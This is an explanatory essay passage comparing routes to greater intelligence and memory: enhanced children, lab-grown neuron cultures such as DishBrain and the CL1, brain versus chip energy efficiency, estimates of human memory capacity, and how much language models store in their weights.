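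The best part of the argument is that an enhanced child would still have a human brain and a human upbringing, and so would be likely to care about the things people care about. Someone who builds an AI or a brain emulation has to get everything right from scratch, including its values, and can then enlarge it without the limit that a skull puts on a brain's size. Enhanced people would also arrive slowly and in small numbers, which would give everyone else time to notice if something was wrong. None of this guarantees that they would be good, because intelligent people can do a great deal of harm and selecting for IQ does not directly improve kindness or judgement.

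The children could not consent to having their genes chosen or edited. Rich families would probably have access first, and governments might try to breed for loyalty as well as ability. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers predicted an arms race in which nuclear powers competed to produce the cleverest and most obedient citizens. Benson-Tilsen wants the law to leave the choice to parents and keep the state out, but the reader replied that such laws matter less in a cold war.

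Timing is the biggest difficulty. If researchers solved the epigenetic problem in 2030 and spent only five years on safety tests, the first children would be 25 in about 2060. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time, and adds that delaying advanced AI only helps if someone can use the delay to find a solution. AI developers would have to wait those three decades before building the systems that these people are supposed to make safe.

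## Growing neurons outside the skull

Implants, drugs and genes act on a brain that has to fit inside a skull and be supplied by one person's blood. Neurons can also grow in a dish. Laboratories turn skin or blood cells into stem cells and then into neurons, which they keep alive on a chip covered with electrodes. If such cultures could keep growing and do useful work, people might add biological capacity much as they add computer chips.

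### Teaching a dish to play Pong

In the best-known experiment, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected cultures of neurons to a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. They called the system DishBrain. Each chip held about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos or about a million human cells grown from stem cells.

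Eight electrodes sent the neurons signals about the ball's position. The choice of electrode indicated its height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 a second, indicated its horizontal position. Other electrodes recorded from "motor" areas. More spikes in one area moved the paddle up, and more in another moved it down.

Kagan and colleagues also needed a way to train the neurons to hit the ball. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same short burst of pulses, while a miss was followed by four seconds of pulses at random places and times. The researchers were testing the free energy principle, a theory which implies that neurons will change their activity to make their input more predictable. If so, the neurons should learn to avoid misses.

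The main test covered 399 sessions of 20 minutes each, 239 of them with 20 cultures that could sense the ball. In the controls, the paddle followed random noise, a chip with no cells on it, or neurons that got no information about the ball. Only the cultures that could sense the ball had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. If the test paired the two parts of each session, dividing the reported test statistics by the square root of the number of sessions suggests average gains of about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells.

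These are respectable effects, but the human cultures started out playing significantly worse than the chip with no cells, so some of their improvement was catching up. By the end, they beat all the controls. In a further 486 sessions, cultures that sensed the ball but got no feedback after a miss did not improve, which is good evidence that feedback drove the learning. The evidence for the theory is weaker, because the pulses after a miss were stronger and longer than those after a hit, as well as less predictable.

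Kagan and colleagues found that the cultures did not reliably keep what they had learned and seemed to learn the game afresh in each session.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared DishBrain with three standard reinforcement learning programs. The cultures did better when each program was limited to 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes. The programs overtook them after tens of thousands of rallies. At a culture's pace, 20,000 rallies would take four days, but a program can play a simulated game far faster. Learning from few examples is most valuable when each one is slow or expensive to get, as with a robot that might break.

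### The argument over sentience

Kagan and colleagues called the neurons sentient, by which they meant that the neurons responded to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers replied in a letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They disputed that the experiment had shown intelligent or sentient behaviour and defended other scientists' hostile reaction.

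Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a modest technical sense, and suggested that papers include glossaries. Their definition is so broad that a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections would arguably meet it. Kagan told Scientific American that the cultures show no signs of consciousness. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), praised the experiment but described the neurons' behaviour as simple circuit responses. *Playing Brains*, an ethics paper, urges caution in case such systems could suffer.

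The experiment shows that neurons in a dish can adapt to feedback within minutes. Calling this sentience encourages readers to imagine much more than the experiment measured.

### The CL1

Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company where Kagan is chief scientific officer, began selling the CL1, a computer based on this work, in 2025. Each CL1 contains human neurons on a chip and equipment that the company says keeps them alive for up to six months. A unit has 59 electrodes and costs $35,000, or $20,000 each in a rack of 30, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). Fudzilla (2025) put the price of remote access at $300 a week. That is $1.79 an hour, about two thirds of what it costs to rent an H100.

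Reports disagree about how many neurons a unit contains. Tom's Hardware's *‘200,000 living human neurons’ on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom* gives about 200,000. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million in a Singapore rack of 20 units, or 800,000 per unit. iDNES.cz's *Firma staví datacentra z živých lidských mozkových buněk. Teoreticky mají spoustu výhod* uses the lower figure and compares one unit to a small mining bee, which has about 234,000 properly wired neurons.

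The Singapore rack started running in August 2026, and the company hopes to expand it to as many as 1,000 units. The company has published no performance benchmarks for the rack. About 40 customers own a CL1 or pay to use one remotely, and 4,000 more are waiting for access, according to Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*.

The neurons are best known for playing Doom, a shooting game, though Kagan says they play it badly. A video can't show how much of the play comes from the neurons and how much from the software that translates between them and the game.

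The same question arises with a CL1 that researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln taught to play the racing game Mario Kart using reservoir computing. In this method, the neurons turn incoming signals into complicated patterns, and the researchers train only a software layer that reads them. Training takes minutes instead of days. Yeni Akit reports that the system could still play after training on other tasks. If the researchers kept the trained software, this may show mainly that the neurons still responded in the same way.

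Cortical Labs and Honda published a more careful test in *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026). The neurons had to steer through a simulated grid by following something like a smell. The researchers tried about 1,300 combinations of settings over more than 4,000 hours and found 12 that consistently produced learning. With those settings, the neurons did better than a reinforcement learning program with the same amount of practice. But a search that large will turn up some settings that look good by luck, so the important question is how well the 12 work in fresh cultures. Neurons learn in real time, so the only way to speed up such a search is to run more cultures at once.

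Other groups use organoids, small balls of brain tissue. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to them. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, reports that human organoids about a millimetre wide identified Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy when several were used together. This is impressive for balls of cells, but ordinary software has read Braille for decades.

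### What stops a culture growing

A brain has blood vessels throughout, so no neuron is far from a supply of oxygen. In a culture, oxygen has to seep in from the surface, and the outer cells use it up before it can get far. For a ball of tissue, the largest radius at which the centre still gets oxygen is

R = √(6DC / M),

where D measures how fast oxygen diffuses, C is its concentration at the surface, and M is how much the tissue consumes. For tissue as active as a working brain, in fluid exposed to air, R is about 0.3 millimetres. Organoids can grow to a few millimetres partly because their cells are less active, and those at the centre often die. Doubling the radius takes four times as much oxygen at the surface. Researchers are trying to grow blood vessels in organoids or pump fluid through fine channels, but nobody has grown anything close to a human brain in size.

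A flat culture avoids the problem by staying thin, so adding capacity means adding dishes. Matching the 86 billion neurons in a brain would take 430,000 CL1s at 200,000 neurons each. They would cost $8.6 billion at the rack price, or about a quarter of that if each unit contains 800,000 neurons. Neurons in separate boxes can't grow synapses to one another, so the cultures would have to be connected by cables.

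The neurons also die, and a CL1 keeps them alive for six months at most. Zhou and colleagues' human neurons took about 90 days to mature. At that rate, a culture would spend about half its life maturing if the six months include that time, and about a third if they don't. Some methods produce active neurons within two to three weeks, which would reduce that share.

No two cultures are alike, because the cells settle and connect at random. In the Pong experiment, cultures whose activity was too uneven across the chip never did better than the controls. Khajehnejad and colleagues list stability and reproducibility among the problems still to solve. Chip factories also make faulty chips, but they can test each one against a fixed design.

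Nobody can copy a trained culture because what it has learned depends on its particular cells, which is the reason Hinton gives for analog hardware. Fifty-nine electrodes can't read the strengths of millions of synapses, and no tool could write those strengths into another dish. An owner can save the software layer used in reservoir computing, but it fits only the culture it was trained with, so every replacement culture has to be trained from scratch.

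### Twenty watts

The usual reason for computing with living neurons is that they need so little energy. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, each operation takes

20 / 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules.

An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, which works out to 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A data centre also needs power for cooling and networking. Amazon's Indiana site needs roughly 1,600 watts for computing power equal to one H100. At that rate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 800 watts, 40 times as much as a brain uses.

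The comparison depends heavily on Carlsmith's estimate. If a brain's work takes only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the data centre could do it on 8 watts and would already be more efficient. If it takes 10¹⁷, the data centre would need 80 kilowatts.

The CL1 is not yet as energy-efficient as a brain. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) gives the company's figure of about 25 watts per unit, which is more than a whole human brain uses. Since each unit has only 200,000 neurons, it uses more than 500,000 times as much power per neuron. Nearly all of that power must go to life support and electronics. Larger cultures could share that equipment among more cells, but growing them requires solving the oxygen problem first.

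### Landauer's limit

Landauer's principle, which Sandberg used to cap the brain's computing power, comes from what happens when a computer erases a bit. It resets the bit to a fixed state, such as 0, whatever the bit held before. Two possible states become one, and the lost disorder has to reappear somewhere else, as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the least heat released is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, that is

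1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

By the estimate above, a brain uses nearly seven million times Landauer's minimum energy for each operation. One operation can involve many erasures, which explains some of the gap.

### Are brains already close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the physics of computing, argues that most of the remaining gap is unavoidable. A switch that uses energy E makes an error with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). At Landauer's minimum, the error probability is one half, which makes the switch useless. Reducing that probability to one in 10¹⁵ takes 50 times as much energy.

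Signals also have to travel. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiny switches and estimates that sending a bit reliably takes 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. Taking the brain's wiring as 10¹⁸ nanometres long and carrying 10 bits a second, the power needed is

10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt,

or perhaps a tenth of that with less reliable signals.

Synapses need energy too. Cannell treats each one as an analog device that multiplies a signal by a weight. Because random noise limits its precision, a synapse needs about 2^(2β) charged particles for β bits of precision. Eight bits need about 65,000 particles, which at a tenth of an electronvolt each comes to about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ such operations a second, the brain would need 0.1 to 1 watt for them.

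The two parts total 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell concludes the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for its size, which fits the upper end of that range. At the lower end, the brain uses 100 times as much power as it needs.

The argument could also explain why brains are slow. If each operation took the same energy, a brain running 1,000 times faster would use 20 kilowatts, and no blood supply could carry away that much heat. Cannell also concludes that if matching the brain uses up most of the efficiency that chips can ever gain, AI is less likely to leap far ahead soon afterwards.

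Critics have disputed the physics. One pointed to ordinary network cable, which carries 10 gigabits a second in each direction over 100 metres using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That works out to 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, at least 20 times less than Cannell's figure for reliable wires. The cable is far too thick for a brain, but it shows that the figure is not a fundamental limit on sending signals.

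A deeper objection is that Cannell measures how efficiently the brain carries out its own method of thinking, when another method might need far less computation. For example, a program that has to calculate the sine of an angle in two steps needs an enormous table of stored answers, but with 200 steps it can work out the answer using almost no memory. Neurons are so slow that a brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a second, so brains could never have evolved to use methods that need thousands of steps in a row, though a chip can use them.

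Critics also mention the mathematician John von Neumann, who achieved far more than most people with a brain that used about the same power. Cannell doubts that the difference was anywhere near tenfold. The calculation is good evidence that a machine built like a brain, and of the same size, couldn't use far less energy, but it doesn't show that a mind has to be built that way.

### Chips that borrow from the brain

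A synapse stores a weight where it is used, while most chips move weights from memory to a processor. Cannell estimates that fetching every weight of a brain-sized network from memory 3 centimetres away would take 3,000 joules. Doing that 100 times a second would draw 300 kilowatts. Serving users in batches divides that power among them, but a single mind running alone would need all of it.

Neuromorphic (brain-inspired) chips put memory beside the processing and compute mainly when a simulated neuron fires. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, is one of the largest such systems. It has 1.15 billion simulated neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. At that power, it uses about 10,000 times as much power per neuron as a human brain.

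Analog chips use the physical behavior of their circuits to do arithmetic. In a common design, each weight is the electrical conductance of a tiny device where two wires cross. Each input is a voltage, and the current through a device is the voltage times the conductance. The currents add up on the output wire, so one step multiplies a whole list of inputs by a whole grid of weights.

These analog chips suit low-precision work. By Cannell's rule, each extra bit of precision takes four times as many charged particles and so four times the energy, and at around eight bits digital circuits start to use less energy. Analog devices also drift, and converting signals to and from digital form uses some of the energy they save. The table compares the figures, though the definition of an "operation" varies slightly between rows.

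| System | Joules per operation |
|---|---|
| Landauer's limit, one bit erased at body temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Analog multiplication at eight bits, Cannell's minimum | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Analog chips in development, mostly below eight bits | 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Human brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Hala Point, Intel's figure for eight bits | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| H100, chip alone | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| H100 with its share of a data centre | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |

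Analog chips may therefore match or beat the brain's energy per operation without living cells. The leading AI companies still run their models on digital chips, which have better software and can all run the same weights.

### When energy matters

The brain's efficiency is worth very little to anyone paying for a single task. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, 800 watts of electricity costs about 6 cents an hour, while renting the same computing power costs $1.38 and a skilled worker costs $60. Food is also a much more expensive fuel than electricity. Someone who spends $10 a day on 2,400 kilocalories pays about $3.60 a kilowatt-hour, so the brain's 20 watts cost about 7 cents an hour.

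Energy matters much more to the total number of minds. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.4 terawatts. That could power about 4 billion brains' worth of computing at 800 watts each, roughly half the number of people alive, or 170 billion at 20 watts each. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, so once electricity limits the number of minds, a chip that does the same work on half the power is worth far more than the 3 cents an hour it saves.

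## Human memory and digital storage

Unlike a computer's storage capacity, a brain's is unknown. Three well-known estimates run from about 125 megabytes to 50 terabytes, a factor of 400,000. They differ so much mainly because one measures what people can show they remember, another what they could have learned, and the third what their synapses could hold.

### What people can show they remember

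The lowest estimate comes from Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), which draws on experiments where people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) explains the method. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory raised the score. Often a second group took the test without having seen the material, which showed how much people could guess. Landauer converted the improvement over guessing into bits and divided it by the time spent studying. If ten minutes of study let someone answer 1,200 yes-or-no questions they would otherwise have had to guess, they retained 1,200 bits, or two per second of study.

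Two bits a second was close to the actual result for every kind of material. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day for 70 years would retain

2 × 57,600 × 365 × 70 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁹ bits.

Landauer used several methods, some of which allowed for forgetting, and the estimates came out at around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

Knowing a whole language may take up only about 1% of the information a person stores over a lifetime. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, put an English speaker's knowledge of the language at 12.5 million bits. Nearly all of this is the meanings of 40,000 words and idioms, at 300 bits each. Grammar takes about 700 bits. These are rough guesses, and their range for the total is 0.8 to 41 million bits.

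Landauer left out skills such as riding a bicycle. His method also finds the fewest bits that could produce a given score, and a brain may use many more. *One Minute Every Moment* makes a similar point about short-term memory by comparing seven digits, which carry 23 bits when perfectly coded, with seven letters, which carry 33. If a person can hold seven of either, the measured size of their memory depends on which one the experimenter tests.

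### What they could have learned

Zheng and Meister, who put human perception and action at about 10 bits a second, calculate how much could get into a brain in the first place. A person who learned at that rate for 100 years without sleeping would take in

10 × 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes.

People are also born with at most 0.8 gigabytes of information in the genome, which has about 3 billion bases worth two bits each. This figure and the one for a century of learning are both generous, because much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and people sleep and forget. Even at the 17.7 bits a second that a champion reached with playing cards, a century of learning would come to only 7 gigabytes.

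### What the synapses could hold

The highest of the three estimates comes from anatomy. A synapse's strength is closely related to its size, so the number of sizes that a brain can reliably set determines how many bits a synapse can hold. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) measured synapses in a block of rat hippocampus of 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. In a few places, one axon had made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes should show how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's size.

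The two were nearly identical. In about 20 such pairs, including some from other animals, the typical variation was 8%, while the largest synapses in the tissue had 60 times the volume of the smallest. That range has room for 26 distinguishable sizes, each about 17% larger than the last, and

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues analysed the same block of tissue by another method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024) and found 24 synapse sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse. Both results depend on very few pairs of synapses, but even halving the number of sizes would remove only one bit per synapse. There is greater uncertainty in assuming that every synapse in a human brain resembles those in a tiny sample of rat hippocampus.

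Zheng and Meister multiply 5 bits per synapse by 10¹⁴ synapses to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 62.5 terabytes, which they round to 50. With 4.7 bits per synapse and 10¹⁵ synapses, the top of Carlsmith's range, the total would be about 590 terabytes.

The figure of 50 terabytes has been called a vast overestimate of what a brain stores, because most combinations of synaptic strengths would not make a working brain. But the figure could be too low in one respect. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* also counts the information in where a synapse grows. If a neuron could put a synapse on any of 1,000 others, the choice would add log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which is twice the information in the synapse's strength.

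The same paper distinguishes between the information an ideal observer could read from the synapses and the information the network itself can store and safely retrieve. There is no agreed way to measure the second quantity. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) proposes a measure for a simple kind of network, because no framework existed. Fifty terabytes is therefore a reasonable size for a file listing the strength of every synapse, but a poor estimate of how much a person knows.

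If Zheng and Meister are right, the brain has about 10,000 times as much capacity as it will ever need. They suggest this leaves room for wasteful methods of storage. Landauer speculated that a large surplus lets people recall facts so flexibly. Either way, a healthy person would gain little from more capacity because they will never fill what they have.

### Learning without noticing

The two lower estimates could miss things that people learn unconsciously and cannot report, and there is good evidence that such learning happens. In *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye*, people later remembered pictures that had been shown with words laid over them to draw attention away. *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment* found that seeing unfamiliar objects affected people's judgements roughly three weeks later,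 even when they could hardly recall the experience.

Neither experiment shows that the amount is large. To fill 50 terabytes in a century, a brain would have to retain about 127,000 bits every second. The eyes could supply that much, since Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one optic nerve at up to 100 million bits a second. But the brain would have to keep more than a thousandth of what that nerve can carry for life, and Zheng and Meister know of no convincing account of what the information would be. Unconscious learning could still multiply their figure many times over. If it stored 100 times as much as conscious learning, the total would be about 400 gigabytes, still less than 1% of the synaptic estimate.

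### What the same amount costs on disk

In November 2026 a 20-terabyte hard disk cost $549.99, or 2.75 cents a gigabyte, according to *20TB WD Elements external HDD is at its lowest price this year* (Bendle, 2026). A year earlier, TechRadar's *Seagate steals Black Friday thunder with 24TB HDD that costs just $239.99* (2025) reported a price of one cent a gigabyte. Both were sale prices for particular models, but ordinary prices have risen too. In a year, the average price of a 4-terabyte disk went from about $120 to $240, and that of an 8-terabyte disk from $200 to $400, according to Engadget's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*.

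Hard disks are in short supply mainly because AI data centres need huge amounts of cheap storage. By February, the manufacturer Western Digital had sold nearly all the disks it could make in 2026, as BGR's *Your Old Hard Drives Are About To Be Far More Valuable* reports. The Internet Archive and Wikimedia, which preserve much of the world's public record, have had trouble finding disks or have had to pay very high prices for them, according to 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage*.

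The table uses the two sale prices.

| What the disk would hold | Size | Cost, November 2025 | Cost, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people retain (Landauer) | 125 megabytes | 0.1 cents | 0.3 cents |
| A century of learning at 10 bits a second | 4 gigabytes | 4 cents | 11 cents |
| The same, with 100 times as much unconscious learning | 400 gigabytes | $4 | $11 |
| Strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses | 50 terabytes | $500 | $1,375 |
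| Strengths of 10¹⁵ synapses | 590 terabytes | $5,900 | $16,200 |

Even after the price rise, storage costs almost nothing compared with the other parts of a digital mind. The highest storage cost in the table is less than the $26,000 that buyers paid for one H100 in 2025.

People don't have to buy their memory, so the main cost of storing information in it is the value of the time spent learning. An hour of study stores 900 bytes at Landauer's estimated rate of two bits a second. If that hour is worth $60, memorising a gigabyte costs $67 million, more than two billion times the price of the same amount of disk space. This explains why people no longer memorise reference material such as telephone directories. The comparison understates the value of study, however, because students also come to understand the material and can use it.

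Disks don't last a human lifetime, so data kept that long has to be copied to new ones. The 20-terabyte model has a two-year warranty, and a careful owner might keep two copies of the data and replace both disks every five years. Storing 4 gigabytes this way for 80 years would cost about $3.50 at present prices, and the last copy would be identical to the first. Some human memories last for decades without any maintenance. One researcher who had practised a visual search task over about 70 sessions was still much faster at it 22 years later.

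### Recognising 2,500 objects

People are very good at recognising pictures they have seen. In one study from the 1970s, people looked at 10,000 scenes for a few seconds each and could later say which of two pictures they had seen with 83% accuracy. However, as *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out, the wrong pictures in such studies were usually very different from the right ones, so someone who remembered only "a wedding" could have chosen correctly.

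In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) made the test harder. Fourteen people spent five and a half hours looking at pictures of 2,500 objects, for three seconds each. They were then shown pairs of pictures and had to pick the one they had seen. They were right 92% of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 88% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state or position. They did not know in advance which details would matter, so they must have remembered many of them.

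Brady and colleagues estimate that this performance takes at least 17.8 bits per picture. They assume that the brain gives each picture a random code and makes mistakes when two pictures share one. With 13.8 bits there are about 14,000 codes, so a new picture has a 16% chance of matching one of the 2,500 already in use. When they match, the person has to guess and is wrong half the time, which gives the observed error rate of 8%. Two more bits distinguish objects of the same kind, and another two distinguish states of the same object. The total is the length of the code, and Brady and colleagues warn that it does not show how much visual information people stored.

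Recognition is also much easier than recall. A participant who recognised nearly all of the objects could not have listed them, let alone drawn them. A disk could return every picture exactly, and at 100 kilobytes each, the whole set would take up less than a cent's worth of disk space.

### Remembering what did not happen

People can confidently remember things that never happened. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with "hit" instead. A week later, 32% of the first group and 14% of the second said they had seen broken glass, though there was none in the film.

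False memories can form without a leading question. When people hear a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", many later recall hearing "sleep", which was not on it. In both experiments, people seem to rebuild the event from fragments and fill the gaps with what would normally be there. This usually works, because beds are associated with sleep and car crashes often break glass.

People also fail to store much of what they see. In one experiment, a researcher asked pedestrians for directions. During each conversation, two people carried a door between the researcher and the pedestrian, and a second researcher hidden behind it took the first one's place. Many pedestrians kept giving directions without noticing the change.

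This is consistent with the picture experiment, where people were trying to remember every detail of one object at a time and could see the right answer during the test, because a witness usually has neither advantage. A disk can also hold false information, but only if someone writes it there or the hardware fails. Software can detect nearly all hardware errors by using a short checksum stored with the data.

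### Finding a memory from part of it

A few notes of a song can bring back its title, the singer and the summer when you first heard it. A plain file system can't do this because it finds files by name, location or an exact string of characters. A search for "fish" will miss a note that mentions only herring.

Brains probably recall a whole memory from a partial cue using networks in which neurons that fire together strengthen their connections to one another. Suppose a memory consists of 100 neurons firing at once, and a cue makes 40 of them fire. Each of the other 60 then receives 40 strengthened signals, enough to make it fire, while neurons outside the memory receive few. As a result, the whole pattern reappears.

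*The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus* analyses the network of neurons in CA3, the part of the hippocampus that links the elements of an experience. The number of memories this network can retrieve is proportional to the number of adjustable connections each neuron receives from the others. The network can also retrieve more memories when each one uses a smaller share of the neurons, because the memories overlap less.

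Vector search gives computers something similar. A trained model converts each passage or picture into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called a vector, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. The computer converts the query in the same way and looks for the closest match. A common measure of closeness for two vectors a and b is

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …) / (length of a × length of b).

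With only three numbers per item, the query "fish" might be (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), the herring note (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and a tax return (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The query's similarity is 0.98 to the note and 0.40 to the tax return, so the search returns the note.

A vector of a thousand four-byte numbers takes up 4 kilobytes, which can be several times the size of the passage it represents. Vectors for a million passages still fit in 4 gigabytes, or 11 cents' worth of disk. Comparing a query with every item in a very large collection is slow, so most systems check only the most likely candidates and occasionally miss the best one.

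Vector search returns the original document rather than a reconstruction, which is its big advantage over human recall. It is worse at combining different kinds of cue. A smell, a mood and a place can together bring back a memory, but a search system can use only the kinds of information its model was trained to convert into vectors. It also returns the closest match even when nothing in the collection is relevant, unless its designers set a minimum similarity.

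### Forgetting

Some forgetting is unavoidable when a brain learns with synapses that have a limited number of strengths. Barrett and van Rossum explain in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (2008) that new memories in such a system automatically overwrite old ones. Suppose that each new memory resets a random 1% of the synapses. After 100 more memories, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the synapses that stored an old memory remain unchanged. If each memory reset only 0.1% of the synapses, the old memory would last ten times as long but would start out one-tenth as strong.

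Forgetting is also useful, because most of what people learn stops mattering. Someone looking for their car needs to remember where they parked today, and memories of the last 200 parking spaces would get in the way. People best remember the facts they have used recently or often, which are also the facts they are most likely to need again. Former psychology students forget researchers' names faster than they forget concepts, which are presumably more useful to them.

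Forgetting sometimes filters out information a person still needs, such as a password. A computer can get most of the benefit of forgetting without losing the information. It can rank old or rarely used records lower in its search results and still keep them, because storage is cheap. Someone who later needs to know where the car was on 3 March can then look it up.

### What a language model holds in its weights

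Language models have an internal memory that resembles a brain's more than a disk's, because each fact is spread over many weights.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a language model's weights can hold. They trained small models (100,000 to 20 million weights) on strings of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn and can only be memorised. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a set of 2,048, so each token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each string carried 704 bits.

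If a model gives the correct token a probability of p, identifying that token takes another −log₂ p bits. An untrained model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 2,048, so all 11 bits are still needed. If training raises the correct token's probability to one half, only one bit is needed, so the model must have stored the other ten. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over all the strings and repeated the experiment with more strings until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million weights, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Across the models, capacity averaged about 3.6 bits per weight.

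Each weight took up 16 bits of computer memory. Doubling that to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits added no capacity. The 3.6 bits per weight measures what a model could reproduce, so it is not directly comparable with the 4.7 bits per synapse, which measures what an observer could distinguish with a microscope.

The number of bits stored per weight also depends on the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight, from experiments with invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per weight in a small set of extra weights added to an already trained model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which had models memorise random labels, found only about 0.8 bits per weight.

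At 0.8 to 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could hold 100 to 450 gigabytes. That is 800 to 3,600 times Landauer's estimate for a person, which makes Hinton's claim that chatbots know thousands of times more than we do look reasonable. But the calculation extrapolates from models at least 50,000 times smaller, and storing random strings is not the same as storing knowledge.

Training text far exceeds this capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store

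(8 × 10⁹ × 3.6) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.002 bits per token,

or one bit for every 500 tokens. It therefore can't memorise most of what it reads. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they were full, then kept less about each passage and began to learn patterns that many passages share. Limited capacity seems to have pushed the models to generalise, much as forgetting leaves people with the concepts and not the names.

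Models state falsehoods fluently partly because they write whatever their weights make probable. If a model has stored a fact well, the probable answer is usually the true one. If it has stored only the general pattern, it produces an answer that fits the pattern. Asked where an obscure Norwegian painter was born, a model might say Oslo because many Norwegian painters were born there, just as people who hear a list of words like "bed" and "rest" often recall hearing "sleep". Training often makes this worse by rewarding correct answers and giving no credit for admitting ignorance, which encourages guessing. False answers can read as well as true ones, so users have to check them against another source.

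Larger models hold more facts, but this is an expensive way to store them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. At one byte per weight, the model would need the memory of at least 13 H100 chips, which cost about $338,000. Even if it stored 450 gigabytes of facts, that would be about $750 a gigabyte, some 27,000 times the price of disk space. The chips also run the model, so only part of that price is for storage. Still, a disk is far cheaper for facts the model rarely needs, as long as the model can find them when it needs them.

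## Looking things up instead of remembering them

A cheap disk can hold far more than a person will ever learn, but its owner benefits only from what they can find and read. Engineers were thinking about this problem before the first hard disk went on sale.

### Amplifying intelligence with tools

Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office, imagined a device called the memex in *As We May Think* (1945). It would store all of a person's books, records and letters on microfilm. Its owner could link any two items, then press a button while viewing one to bring up the other. Bush thought records were hard to use because people file them alphabetically or numerically, while the mind works by association.

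Someone who added 5,000 pages a day to the memex would need hundreds of years to fill it. But reading one day's additions would take 100 hours, at 300 words a page and 250 words a minute.

Douglas Engelbart took the phrase "intelligence amplification" from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963). He meant that good tools, language and methods, and the training to use them, let a person solve problems they otherwise couldn't, even though their native intelligence stays the same.

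One of Engelbart's examples was a portable device that could find any dictionary definition in under three seconds. Another was a typewriter that could copy and rearrange passages from old drafts, so writers could put down their thoughts in any order and easily sort them out later. Both devices now exist, and the second has changed how people write.

### Otto's notebook

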